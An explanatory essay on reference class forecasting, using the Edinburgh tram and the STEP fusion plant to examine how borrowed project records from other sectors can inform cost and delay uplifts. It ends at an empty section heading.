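# Forecasting cost and delay for a technology with no track record by borrowing reference classes from other sectors

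## What a reference class forecast is, and what a new technology lacks

Reference class forecasting predicts what a planned project will cost, or how long it will take, from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects, called the reference class. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the groundwork in 1979 in their research on judgement under uncertainty, and the British transport ministry made the method official procedure in 2004. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, by Brown, Lux and Cowan, reports that the British government now requires such a forecast for every project in its major projects portfolio. One of these projects is STEP, a prototype plant intended to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei.

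Nobody has finished a fusion power plant, so forecasters have no record of similar projects and borrow records from other sectors instead. How useful those records can be depends on what a reference class forecast normally takes from the record of similar projects.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman once belonged to a team that took eight years to write a school curriculum in Israel. During the work, each member wrote down how many more months it would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same point. He said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate of 30 months or less.

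Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the episode in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The forecasts on the slips of paper were inside views, based on the project's tasks, its staff and the obstacles they could imagine. The expert's recollection was an outside view, based on the outcomes of similar projects rather than the details of this one.

Inside views tend to be too low for two reasons. The first is optimism bias, the unintended tendency of planners to underestimate cost, time and risk. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites an experiment in which students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 more than they had predicted. The second, which the paper also describes, is anchoring. People start from the figure in an existing plan and adjust it too little, so the contingency they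 add is usually too small.

Planners also understate costs on purpose. When cities compete for the same national grant, the city with the honest estimate may lose. The evidence for this is more indirect. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a stated cause of wrong traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. This fits the explanation, because rail projects, unlike road projects, typically competed for discretionary money, but the study covered traffic forecasts rather than cost forecasts.

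If the misses came only from poor data and crude models, they should roughly cancel out, and they should shrink as the profession learns. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over seventy years. The median rail project also overran by about 40%, so a few runaway projects alone don't explain the rail average.

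A forecaster who takes the outside view does not need to know whether optimism or deception distorted past estimates, because past outcomes reflect both. But the correction fits only if the people behind the new estimate are about as optimistic, or as deceptive, as the people behind the old ones.

### Three steps

The working procedure comes from *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), a guidance document for the British Department for Transport.

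First, the forecaster chooses a class of finished projects. Flyvbjerg had cost data on 353 transport projects, threw out 85 because the data were poor, and kept the 252 in Europe and North America: 172 roads, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels.

Second, the forecaster sets out the distribution of outcomes. For each project this means calculating the overrun,

overrun = actual cost ÷ estimated cost − 1,

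with inflation removed and with the estimate taken, where possible, from the moment of the decision to build. A project that costs twice its estimate has an overrun of 100%. The forecaster then sorts the overruns from smallest to largest and notes what share of the class lies at or below each value. Abandoned projects drop out at this point, since they have no final cost. A class built this way would have missed the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

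Third comes the placing of the new project in the distribution. The default is to treat it as an ordinary member of the class. Its planners may claim a better position only if they have evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did, and the guidance warns that optimism can creep back in here, because the placing is partly a matter of intuition. (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo add further steps that pull an intuitive placing back toward the class average.)

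The result is an uplift, the percentage to add to an estimate to reach a chosen chance of staying within budget. If half the projects in the class overran by 40% or less, an uplift of 40% gives the P50 budget, which has a 50% chance of not being exceeded. Likewise, the P80 budget adds the overrun that 80% of the class stayed within. A funder with many projects can work at P50, because savings on one project cover overruns on another. For a single project with no further money available, Flyvbjerg recommends P80 or P90.

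### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded practical use was in October 2004. A company owned by Edinburgh's council wanted to build a tram line from the city centre to the airport, and a committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering consultancy Arup to review the business case. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism bias. Arup applied the department's new rail uplifts to the same base cost.

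| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift, rail class | Budget on a £255m base | Uplift, road class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (P50) | 40% | £357m | 15% |
| 60% | 45% | £370m | 24% |
| 70% | 51% | £385m | 27% |
| 80% (P80) | 57% | £400m | 32% |
| 90% (P90) | 68% | £428m | 45% |

Arup reported the P50 and P80 figures, £357 million and £400 million, against the promoters' total of about £320 million. It added that even these were probably low. The uplifts describe how far costs rise after the decision to build, and the tram was still at an earlier and vaguer stage. (The uplifts themselves have since become dated: *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) revised the data behind them.)

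The road column is there because the promoters' draft business case of May 2005 classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road schemes. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, call this an unusual assumption. By the final business case of December 2007, the promoters had dropped the outside view altogether. The team listed the risks it could identify, gave each a likelihood and a cost, and simulated the combinations. It arrived at an allowance of 15%, which it described as a P90 figure, compared with a P90 of 68% for the rail class.

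The tram opened in May 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million. Brown and colleagues convert this to £628 million in 2004 prices and compare it with Arup's forecast. By that comparison, the tram cost 146% more than the base cost and 57% more than even the P80 budget.

This result doesn't show whether the method works. The promoters' 25% was too little and the outside view came closer, but any larger allowance would have come closer, even a made-up one. Going over the P80 budget doesn't refute the forecast either, since one project in five should exceed a correct P80. Checking a P80 requires a series of forecasts and a count of how often the outcome exceeded the forecast.

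The forecast and the outcome also describe somewhat different projects. The line in Arup's *Edinburgh Tram Line 2 Review of Business Case* (2004) was 18 km long and included a shuttle to Newbridge. The council later approved a different route, from the airport through the centre to Newhaven, and then cut it short at York Place, leaving 14 km. Flyvbjerg and Budzier measure the overrun from the 2007 business case, when the decision to build was made, and get 52% in real terms. In the rail class, the overrun is 51% at P70 and 57% at P80. By this measure the tram's overrun was bad but fairly common, and a P80 uplift on the 2007 estimate would have covered it, but measured from 2004 it lies far outside the range of the class.

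Even the 52% probably understates the overrun, because the 2007 estimate was for the longer line and already contained the 15% allowance. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the public inquiry later put the best estimate of the total cost at £835.7 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 24* lists among the causes the pricing assumptions in the main construction contract, delays in moving underground utilities, and a failure to pass design risk to the private sector. An outside view would have predicted none of these events, only the usual size of an overrun, whatever its cause.

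### Broad enough and narrow enough

The Edinburgh forecast depended entirely on the 46 rail projects. Flyvbjerg's rule is that a reference class must have enough projects to support statistics and that those projects must be "truly comparable" with the new one, but meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other.

A broader class makes the upper end of the forecast more stable. In a class of 46, about nine projects lie above P80 and four or five above P90. The 2004 guidance accepts classes of ten, where only two projects lie above P80 and one above P90, so one unlucky project can move the upper end a long way. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend 20 to 30 projects as a start. To reach 46, the guidance had to relax comparability. Only three of the projects were British, and light rail, which includes trams, was grouped with metros and main lines. The authors judged the risks to be similar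 but had too few light rail projects to test this.

A second Edinburgh forecast shows how having more past projects lets analysts choose a closer reference class. In 2019 the city was planning the tram stretch from York Place to Newhaven, which it had earlier dropped. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* drew on 152 light rail projects from around the world. The analysts tested whether region, length, age or type made a difference to overruns. Only type did. Extensions of existing lines overran by less than new lines, so the analysts kept the 89 extensions and dropped the rest. The P50 uplift was 17%, against 40% in the older rail class, while the P80 uplift was 57% in both. The extension opened in 2023 and cost £207 million, according to STV News' *Trams cost 'underestimated by £231m' amid 'litany of failures'*. That was between the P50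 budget of £192 million and the P80 budget of £258 million.

Even for specialists with good data, it is not obvious how wide a reference class should be. A year before the extension forecast, Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared 63 light rail projects with other rail projects, found them statistically similar, and advised against using a class of light rail alone because that would discard information. The 2019 forecast, which Budzier led under Flyvbjerg's supervision, used only light rail projects and narrowed the class further. In both cases, the analysts had outcomes for the kind of project they wanted to forecast and could compare them with outcomes for related kinds of project.

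That comparison is impossible with a new technology. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects, by which he means projects new to their planners. Edinburgh's planners, for example, had never built a modern tram, although many other cities had. He concedes that the class is harder to choose when the technology itself is unfamiliar. The 2009 article says the same, calling the choice a matter of "both art and science".

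There is some evidence that this deeper kind of novelty itself adds to overruns. The 2009 article cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneer process plants, which were chemical works of a new type owned by firms such as 3M and DuPont. They cost more than twice their initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing at less than 75% of their design capacity. Part of the cost overrun reflects how early the initial estimates were made. Still, the article describes forecasts for ordinary process plants as more accurate, because firms build them more often and learn from them. If so, a reference class of ordinary plants, however large, would have given the pioneer plants too small an uplift.

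Both narrow and broad reference classes are therefore a problem for a forecaster facing a first fusion plant. The narrow class, finished fusion power plants, is empty. Brown and colleagues doubt that it will ever be large enough for statistical analysis, partly because private companies may not share their costs. Broadening the class to fission plants, then large science facilities, then space missions adds finished projects, but each step adds ones that have less in common with the target project, the one being forecast. The result is a mixed reference class, a class pooled from several sectors because the new technology has no finished projects. It can easily reach 30 members, or 300, and the forecaster can calculate its P80, the overrun that 80% of the pooled projects did not exceed. However large the pool, that P80 is a forecast for a fusion plant only if there are grounds for treating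 the plant as one more draw from the pool.

Borrowing a reference class from other sectors takes three steps. The forecaster first has to choose the source sectors, whose finished projects will stand in for the missing ones, and justify the choice with reasons that don't depend on the forecast it produces. The forecaster then tests whether the overruns in those sectors are similar enough to pool. Finally, the forecaster corrects for any remaining mismatch between the class and the target project by adjusting the size of the uplift or the width of the forecast. The second step is the hardest for a new technology, because the forecaster can compare the source sectors only with one another.

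## Choosing projects from other sectors: the case of fusion power plants

A forecaster first has to decide whether to borrow from other sectors at all. Some specialists hold that the record of other projects is useful for any project, however new. Others think the method fails once designs differ too much. STEP's cost team has built a mixed reference class, although members of the team have also written that STEP has no comparable projects.

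### Whether to borrow at all

According to *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), planners often mistake a project that is new to them for one that is new to the world. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this uniqueness bias and expect it to raise overruns, because managers who think their project is unique see nothing to learn from others.

To test this, they contacted 365 organisations, of which 34 shared records of estimated and actual performance for 1,365 finished IT projects. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 recent projects, who rated from one to ten how unique, and therefore hard to compare, their project was. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point went with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher, or 45 points across the scale. The risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) rose from 1% at the lowest rating to 37% at the highest,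 though the paper's regression coefficients give about 30% for the highest. The ratings had no significant relation to delay.

When the researchers checked the managers' ratings, they found similar projects in the same organisation or industry for all 59 projects rated seven or more. One manager had described the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic as absolutely unique, although his company already ran the package at nearly 1,000 other sites.

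The managers rated their projects after finishing them, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The authors doubt that this explains the pattern, but they can't rule it out statistically. A bigger problem for fusion is that every highly rated project had precedents, so the sample contains no project that was truly new. The survey is a good reason to distrust claims of uniqueness, but it can't show how well borrowed records predict the cost of a project without precedents.

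The authors turn to individual cases for that. They write that NASA's leaders refused to treat the Apollo moon landings as exceptional, because hundreds of earlier American and Soviet spaceflights had already used the basic technology. This shows that even Apollo had precedents, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used them to forecast its cost.

In their Swedish case, which comes closer, an official had to decide how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste. No country had yet dismantled a fleet of reactors as planned work, and Flyvbjerg at first told the official that he couldn't help. But the official had noticed that his consultants put the risk of cost increases below the risk that Flyvbjerg had measured for roads, bridges and railways, which was odd because people have been building those for far longer. The official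 proposed taking the transport figures as a floor and assuming that the nuclear risk was higher. This became national policy, and the government could adjust the payments later as it learned more.

Using projects from another sector to set a floor on risk requires a much weaker assumption than using them as a reference class. Sweden had to assume only that dismantling reactors is at least as risky as building railways, not that the two belong in the same class.

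Locatelli (2018) takes a stricter view in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*. Where nuclear power stations differ only moderately in design, he suggests building the reference class from construction times instead of budgets, since times need no correction for inflation, exchange rates or financing terms. Where designs differ radically, he calls reference class forecasting "not applicable" and would instead use benchmarking, which means identifying the characteristics of past projects that were associated with good or bad results and checking whether the new project shares them.

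This leaves open how different the projects can be before the comparison stops being useful. Benchmarking has the same problem, because it also needs finished projects. Locatelli cites his own analysis of 44 European megaprojects, five of them nuclear, which linked success to better dealings with outside stakeholders such as environmental groups and regulators. Anyone who applies that lesson to a nuclear plant assumes that the causes of failure carry over from other sectors.

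Studies that varied the reference class give his caution better support. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. In one of these, Batselier and Vanhoucke forecast the cost of a construction project from four classes, which ranged from construction in general to office finishing works. The reference class forecast beat two standard techniques only when the class was similar enough to the project. Awojobi and Jenkins reached a similar conclusion from a dam in Uganda. Both are single cases from sectors with many finished projects, so they can't show how similar a class must be to fusion plants for the method to work. But if similarity matters this much within construction, a forecaster can't assume that railways are similar enough to fusion plants.

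A reference class supplies the percentage by which earlier estimates missed, not a price, so STEP can use one even though it has no similar plant from which to price components. *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties* (Nawal, Lux and colleagues, 2024) states that STEP lacks benchmarking data and comparable projects, yet it appeared in the same journal issue as the description of STEP's reference class, and Lux and Cowan co-wrote both papers. The two papers are compatible because Nawal and colleagues were trying to put error ranges on individual items such as the magnets and the blanket, the layer around the hot fuel that captures neutrons and breeds new fuel. Finished projects can't supply costs for those items, but many of them show how far large organisations miss when they price things that nobody has built, so Nawal and colleagues recommend a reference class for correcting the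 total.

The distinction is missing from APM's *Without precedent*, a 2026 article from the British Association for Project Management, which lists reference cases and benchmarking data among the things that fusion does not offer. (In 2019 the association had dropped the word "unique" from its definition of a project, a change that Flyvbjerg and colleagues welcome.)

Without a borrowed reference class, the budget depends on the planners' own allowance. Borrowing is therefore justified even for fusion, but only to make a rough correction or set a floor. A forecaster who wants a precise P80 from the pool needs projects that are more similar to fusion plants, as Locatelli asks.

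### How STEP built its class

The STEP programme commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects from around the world. Brown and colleagues report that the projects came from numerous sectors and were worth over $600 billion in total, or about $2.4 billion each on average. The programme used this class to derive initial P50 uplifts for cost and duration, but the results are confidential.

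As a check, the team then searched public data for programmes similar to STEP in scale, complexity and novelty. Exact matches were hard to find, so it used a small collection of case studies. Their average cost figure was 118%, which appears to be the increase over the initial estimates but could be the final cost as a percentage of them. If it is the increase, an estimate of £5 billion would become £10.9 billion.

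Brown and colleagues warn that the public set has fewer projects than the usual minimum of 20 to 30. They still conclude from it that fusion projects might consider an uplift of more than 100% on their initial estimates, and possibly a higher one early in design.

The public set is of little use to outsiders for checking the confidential class, because they have no published figure to compare it with. Even with one, the comparison would be difficult, because a P50 is a median and 118% is an average, and a few very large overruns can raise an average well above the median. Oxford Global Projects found an average cost overrun of 95% and a median of 47% among 128 pressurised water reactors, the most common type of fission reactor. A public average of 118% could therefore be consistent with a confidential P50 of half that size. The two sets may also overlap, since a consultant assembling 250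 large projects would probably include some of the well-known ones. Agreement between the sets would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

Reference classes that mix sectors have since appeared in the wider literature on fusion costs. In *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) describe programmes such as STEP as drawing on four kinds of project: fission plants, large science facilities, space missions and major transport infrastructure. Their examples of science facilities are the ITER fusion experiment, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the European Spallation Source, which produces neutrons for research. They acknowledge doubts about whether risk patterns from one sector apply to another, but call the practice "the only pragmatic route" for now to data-based corrections for optimism.

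Their account doesn't show that the practice is widespread. Its source for the mixed classes is the paper by Brown and colleagues, and Woodruff and colleagues find less use of such corrections in American studies of fusion pilot plants. The account does explain why forecasters borrow from other sectors. Public records often give only the estimate at the final investment decision and the final cost, while earlier estimates and detailed lists of risks stay private. Fusion forecasters therefore have few ways to learn even from existing fusion experiments.

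"Only" is a little too strong. AACE International, a cost engineering association, publishes typical accuracy ranges that depend on how complete a design is. For the roughest estimates, the top of the 80% confidence range for the actual cost is 30% to 100% above the estimate, or higher for novel projects. Woodruff and colleagues plan to attach these ranges to their own fusion estimates. The ranges are easy to apply, but if 118% is a true overrun, the average project in STEP's public set finished above the top of the usual range. Nawal and colleagues also expect some of STEP's uncertainties to exceed the usual range. Sweden's floor is another pragmatic option, and it requires less similarity than a mixed class does.

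### Scale, complexity and novelty as criteria

A criterion is useful for choosing a reference class if it helps predict overruns. The evidence that STEP's three criteria do this is uneven, though all three sound sensible.

Some evidence supports choosing projects of similar scale. Locatelli cites a study of 245 large dams in which Ansar and colleagues found that cost overruns grew with the size of the dam but did not differ significantly by region, type of dam or decade of construction.

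The evidence on whether novelty adds to overruns is conflicting. RAND's data on pioneer process plants suggest that it does. Oxford Global Projects, using data on 202 fission reactors, found no significant difference in cost overrun between first-of-a-kind plants (the first built to a new design) and later copies. The first-of-a-kind plants also had significantly smaller delays. But the database had cost overruns for only seven of them and delays for only five, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference in cost. A first-of-a-kind fission plant is also much less novel than a fusion plant, because engineers already know how to run fission reactors.

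Complexity is the hardest of the three to define. Brown and colleagues describe it as having many components, people and interfaces to coordinate, which is true of nearly every billion-dollar project. In the IT survey, managers who reported complex technical processing also tended to rate their projects as unique. After the researchers controlled for the uniqueness ratings, complexity did not significantly improve the prediction of extreme overruns.

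Without a measure for each criterion, two analysts could apply all three and choose different reference classes. For example, Woodruff and colleagues list railways, which can be as large as a fusion plant and involve as many contractors but usually rely on familiar technology. By the Swedish reasoning, railways could set a lower bound for a fusion forecast. If novelty does raise overruns, giving railways the same weight as the other projects would lower the forecast.

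### Which projects get into the class

Loose criteria also give the analyst's memory too much influence. Projects that went badly wrong attract audits, inquiries and newspaper coverage, so they are the easiest to find in public data. Brown and colleagues recount three case histories in detail: the Edinburgh tram, the Crossrail railway in London and the HS2 high-speed line. All three are among Britain's best-known overruns.

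Overrepresenting notorious projects in a reference class can inflate the average overrun. Suppose that 40 projects meet the criteria, of which 30 overran by 40% and ten notorious ones by 200%. The average overrun is 80%, but a researcher who finds all ten notorious projects and only ten of the others will report 120%.

Other kinds of selection, such as the loss of abandoned projects, push the figure down. Organisations that keep good records and agree to share them are probably better managed than most, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede about their own sample. Cantarelli and colleagues cite Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's warning that forecasters may pick too few cases, or cases that are too favourable. STEP's public set seems more likely to include too many famous failures. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether selection pushes the confidential class's figure up or down. The class's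 size doesn't protect against this, because if the same bias affects every sector, 250 projects will only reproduce it more precisely.

Analysts can also choose which projects to include based on their overruns. Oxford Global Projects found that overruns in its reactor data differed between regions, and suggested perhaps excluding American reactors from a broad class for cost and Japanese reactors from a broad class for delay. There may be good reasons to exclude a country, such as a licensing system different from the one the new plant will face, but they would normally apply to both cost and delay. A forecaster who excludes a country only because its overruns look different is partly choosing the forecast.

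### A written inclusion rule

Lovallo and his co-authors recommend that forecasters assemble a large pool of projects before selecting from it by stated criteria. For a plant like STEP, the rule might read as follows, with illustrative thresholds.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pool | Every project on lists compiled for other purposes, such as a regulator's register of reactors or a space agency's full list of missions |
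| Scale | An estimate of at least $1 billion in today's prices at the decision to build |
| Novelty | At that date, at least one system that the project could not work without had never operated at full scale |
| Complexity | At least five major systems from different suppliers had to work together before the project could start operating |
| Status | Finished, or cancelled after the decision to build |
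| Records | A documented estimate from the decision to build and, for finished projects, a documented final cost |

The pool comes first because a complete list includes little-known successes as well as scandals. The scale rule uses estimated rather than final cost for a similar reason. If the threshold applied to final cost, a project estimated at $600 million would enter the class if it cost $1.3 billion, but not if it kept to its budget. That rule would put too many overruns in the class.

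The novelty rule lets analysts judge novelty from documents instead of relying on opinion. It would exclude a railway with standard signalling but include a particle accelerator that depended on an untried type of magnet. Two people should apply the rule separately, using only documents from before the decision to build, because hindsight makes troubled projects look more novel than they seemed at the time. Ideally neither would know the final cost, though this is hardly possible for famous projects. The complexity rule is cruder, since the number of suppliers depends partly on how the owner splits up the contracts, but two analysts would at least get the same count.

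A forecast should separately state what share of the eligible projects were cancelled. The forecaster should also publish a list of every project considered, with the reason for each exclusion, and repeat the calculation with other thresholds, such as $500 million and $2 billion. If the P50 changes substantially, the forecast depends on a choice of threshold that nobody can defend firmly.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a more elaborate measure by Zarghami, which calculates how far past projects are from the new one in cost, duration and scope, so that the forecaster can drop the most distant ones. This works better for a new bridge than for a fusion plant, whose cost and duration are still in doubt, and it leaves out novelty. Winch, whom they also quote, calls for a measure of how unique a project is, arguing that megaprojects are relatively unique even if their promoters exaggerate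 it.

STEP is still at a stage where such a rule would be useful. The UK government's *A new energy revolution* (2026) allocates £1.3 billion up to 2029 to UK Fusion Energy, the public company in charge of STEP. It also provides for buying the site at West Burton in Nottinghamshire and building test facilities there by the summer of 2028. In March 2026 the company appointed a construction consortium, ILIOS, for a first tranche of work worth £200 million over three years.

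The design is not finished. In November the company invited bids for five engineering contracts worth up to £115 million, covering the blanket, the fuel cycle, the control system, testing and the integration of the whole plant. World Nuclear News' *Bids invited for construction of UK prototype fusion plant* (2026) gives 29 January 2027 as the deadline. The plant is due to start operating by 2040 and deliver more than 100 megawatts of net electricity.

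STEP, which had published no total cost as of 2024, will therefore probably revise its estimate several times before it has a finished plant to learn from. If it also changes its reference class, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a lower uplift reflects a better design or a comparison with projects that had smaller overruns. Edinburgh's promoters made a similar change when they classed their tram as standard civil engineering. If STEP published its rule for including projects before the next estimate, outsiders could at least see such a change.

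## Measuring overruns the same way in every sector

The overrun a forecaster calculates for a project depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. If the railway records start from a detailed final business case and the space records from an early press release, space missions will seem to overrun by more, even if both sectors estimate equally well.

### Which estimate to start from

A large project usually has several estimates before construction begins: a first public figure, one or more business cases, and the estimate at the decision to build. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) covers 78 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. On average, these cost 16.5% more than the estimate at the decision to build, but the estimate had already risen by 63.4% between the first figure and that decision. For 37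 of the projects, the researchers could also separate changes before and after the start of construction. Estimates for these rose by another 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, and the final cost was 4.5% below the estimate at the start of construction.

An imaginary project that followed these averages would look like this. (Averages don't strictly multiply, so the table is only an illustration.)

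| Stage | Estimate or cost | Overrun measured from this stage |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | €100m | 87% |
| Decision to build | €163m | 14% |
| Start of construction | €196m | −4.5% |
| Completion | €187m | |

Most researchers measure overruns from the decision to build. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003), Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter defend this choice, arguing that a baseline should reflect what the decision-makers knew when they approved the project. They were responding to the managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, who wanted a later baseline, from after their companies had taken charge.

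That is a good rule for judging decisions, but a forecaster needs a baseline from the same stage as the estimate that will receive the uplift. The forecast will be too low if the class starts from later, more mature estimates, and too high if it starts from earlier ones.

Even the decision to build can be hard to date, because governments sometimes commit to a project informally long before the formal vote. In two Dutch cases, the overrun was four to five times larger when measured from the informal commitment than from the formal vote.

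Delays should also be measured from the same starting point in every sector. Suppose a government approves a project in 2010, plans to build it from 2012 to 2020, and opens it in 2024. The four-year delay is 40% of the planned time from approval to opening, but 50% of the planned construction time.

### Estimate classes

The date of an estimate is a poor guide to how much design work lies behind it. AACE International, the cost engineering association, therefore sorts estimates into five classes by how fully the project is defined. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011) gives these typical values for process plants such as refineries.

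| Class | Project definition complete | Typical use | Low end of range | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorising a budget | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30–75% | Cost control or bids | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking estimates or bids | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

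About 80% of final costs should fall between the low and high ends. Each end is a range because accuracy also depends on factors such as how familiar the technology is. AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) adds that, for highly complex or poorly managed projects, the high end can be more than twice the published value.

The guide also shows that the estimate behind a decision to build is more detailed in some sectors than in others. Most industries can reasonably commit full funding at Class 3. Oil producers may commit at Class 4 because they have to sign development agreements, while governments often wait for tenders, which puts them at Class 2. A reference class that mixes sectors can therefore measure every overrun from the decision to build and still combine rough estimates with detailed ones.

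STEP's concept-stage estimates were even rougher, and Nawal and colleagues expected them to reach Class 3 only around the start of construction. They thought the estimates were unlikely to reach Class 1, partly because STEP plans to do detailed design and construction at the same time.

An uplift measured from the decision to build is too small for such a design because it leaves out the estimate's growth before that decision. In the Dutch illustration, a forecaster who added 14% to the first estimate would budget €114 million for a project that cost €187 million. The correct uplift is about 87%, which combines both periods of growth (1.63 × 1.14 ≈ 1.87).

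*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* gives separate uplifts for three successive business cases. For British rail projects, the P80 uplift is 121% at the strategic case, 77% at the outline case, and 60% at the full business case, when the government decides to build. The average overrun also falls, from 56% to 30%, but the P50 uplift is 19% at every stage. The analysts attribute the constant P50 partly to anchoring. Big changes of scope affect a minority of projects, so they raise the upper end of the distribution without changing the median.

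Between the full and the strategic case, the P80 uplift rises by exactly 61 percentage points for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The analysts probably estimated one effect of project stage and added it to every class, in which case the five increases are a single piece of evidence. The constant P50 is also a poor guide for fusion, because it depends on the typical transport project keeping roughly the same scope, and a fusion plant at the concept stage probably won't.

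### Prices and inflation

The Edinburgh tram's 146% overrun on its 2004 base cost would be 204% without correcting for inflation. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, studies report different average overruns mainly because some use nominal prices and others use real prices.

Leaving inflation in the overrun figures makes the forecast too high, especially when the reference class contains long projects. Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and spending centres on the midpoint of the project. A four-year project that exactly meets its estimate in real terms will then appear to overrun by 6%, and a fifteen-year project by 25%. The forecast will be too low if the original estimate already allowed for inflation and the forecaster removes inflation only from the final cost.

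The choice of price index also affects the measured overrun. The Dutch researchers used construction indices, whereas the British analysts used an index for the whole economy. When construction prices rise faster than other prices, the general index leaves the difference in the overrun. That is defensible, but a forecaster who then adds a separate allowance for construction inflation counts that difference twice. Calculating each overrun in the project's own currency is safest, because converting the estimate and the final cost at different years' exchange rates can make a currency movement look like an overrun.

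### Changes of scope

The managers of the Danish links also objected to counting the cost of design changes that politicians had approved, for example to protect the environment. *Megaprojects and Risk* counted them anyway. Counting them is right for a forecast if the new project's funder will have to pay for similar changes. Removing them from the reference class makes the uplift too low, unless the budget covers such changes separately.

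AACE's accuracy ranges exclude scope changes, so they aren't directly comparable with most recorded overruns. If a reference class has larger overruns than the Class 5 range, part of the difference may come from scope changes.

A project's scope can also shrink, as the Edinburgh tram's did, and the recorded overrun is then too low. Where the records allow, the forecaster should work out what the original estimate would have been for the scope that was built, and report the overrun against both estimates.

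### Contingency

Suppose a plant has a base cost of £100 million and a contingency of £20 million, and ends up costing £150 million. It has overrun its base cost by 50% and its full budget by 25%. Either figure can serve as an uplift if the forecaster applies it to the same kind of estimate it was measured against. Adding 50% to the next plant's full budget counts contingency twice and makes the forecast too high, while adding 25% to its base cost makes the forecast too low.

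Published records differ on whether cost estimates include contingency. The Dutch estimates usually included it, so the Dutch overruns count only spending beyond it. The British analysts removed contingency from their estimates and advise planners to apply the uplifts only to base costs. Pooling the two sets without a correction would make Dutch projects look better than they were.

The issue also affects STEP. Nawal and colleagues describe a procedure in which planners add allowances for uncertainty and identified risks to the base cost, then use a reference class to correct the total for any remaining optimism. This works only if the class measures overruns against estimates with similar allowances. Using the British transport uplifts would count risk twice. Love and colleagues, quoted in the 2025 review by Cantarelli and colleagues, criticise the whole method as a "contingency on a contingency".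 Their objection is sound when the class and the estimate treat contingency differently, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by using base costs for both.

### Contributions in kind

International science projects often receive equipment instead of money. ITER's members, for instance, make most of its components themselves and receive credit at values agreed in advance. If a member gets €100 million of credit for a set of magnets but spends €160 million making them, the project's central accounts still show €100 million, and the overrun appears only in the member's own accounts, if anywhere. A reference class that relies on central accounts will therefore give too low an uplift. The uplift will be too high if the estimate covers only the central cash budget while the final cost includes everyone's spending.

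### Unfinished and cancelled projects

The latest cost forecast for an unfinished project can still rise, so treating it as the final cost will usually understate the overrun. The Dutch researchers accepted costs from before completion only when a project had spent at least 90% of its budget. But excluding every unfinished project creates another bias, because troubled projects tend to take longer and so are more likely to be missing from the reference class.

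Leaving out cancelled projects is a bigger problem. Brown and colleagues report that the American fusion experiment NCSX was cancelled after large overruns, even though outside experts had validated its early estimates. Its planners had greatly underestimated how much rework the components would need to meet the design's quality requirements. A reference class of finished projects excludes NCSX, even though it has more in common with a fusion power plant than any railway does.

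A partial remedy is to enter a cancelled project's last cost forecast as a minimum for its final cost. Suppose a class has 16 finished projects and four cancelled ones, and all four were heading for larger overruns than any finished project. With the finished projects alone, the P80 is the 13th smallest overrun. With all 20, it is the 16th, which is the largest overrun of any finished project. The remedy suits projects that ended because of their cost. If a government cancels a project for political reasons in its first year, when the forecast still equals the original estimate, entering its overrun as exactly 0% would wrongly lower the uplift.

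Recorded overruns also depend on which projects won approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, point out that if governments build only what looks favourable on paper, they will tend to pick projects with underestimated costs, even if every estimator is honest. Overruns from projects chosen this way may be too high to predict the overrun of a project that had no competitors.

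### Ratios and overruns

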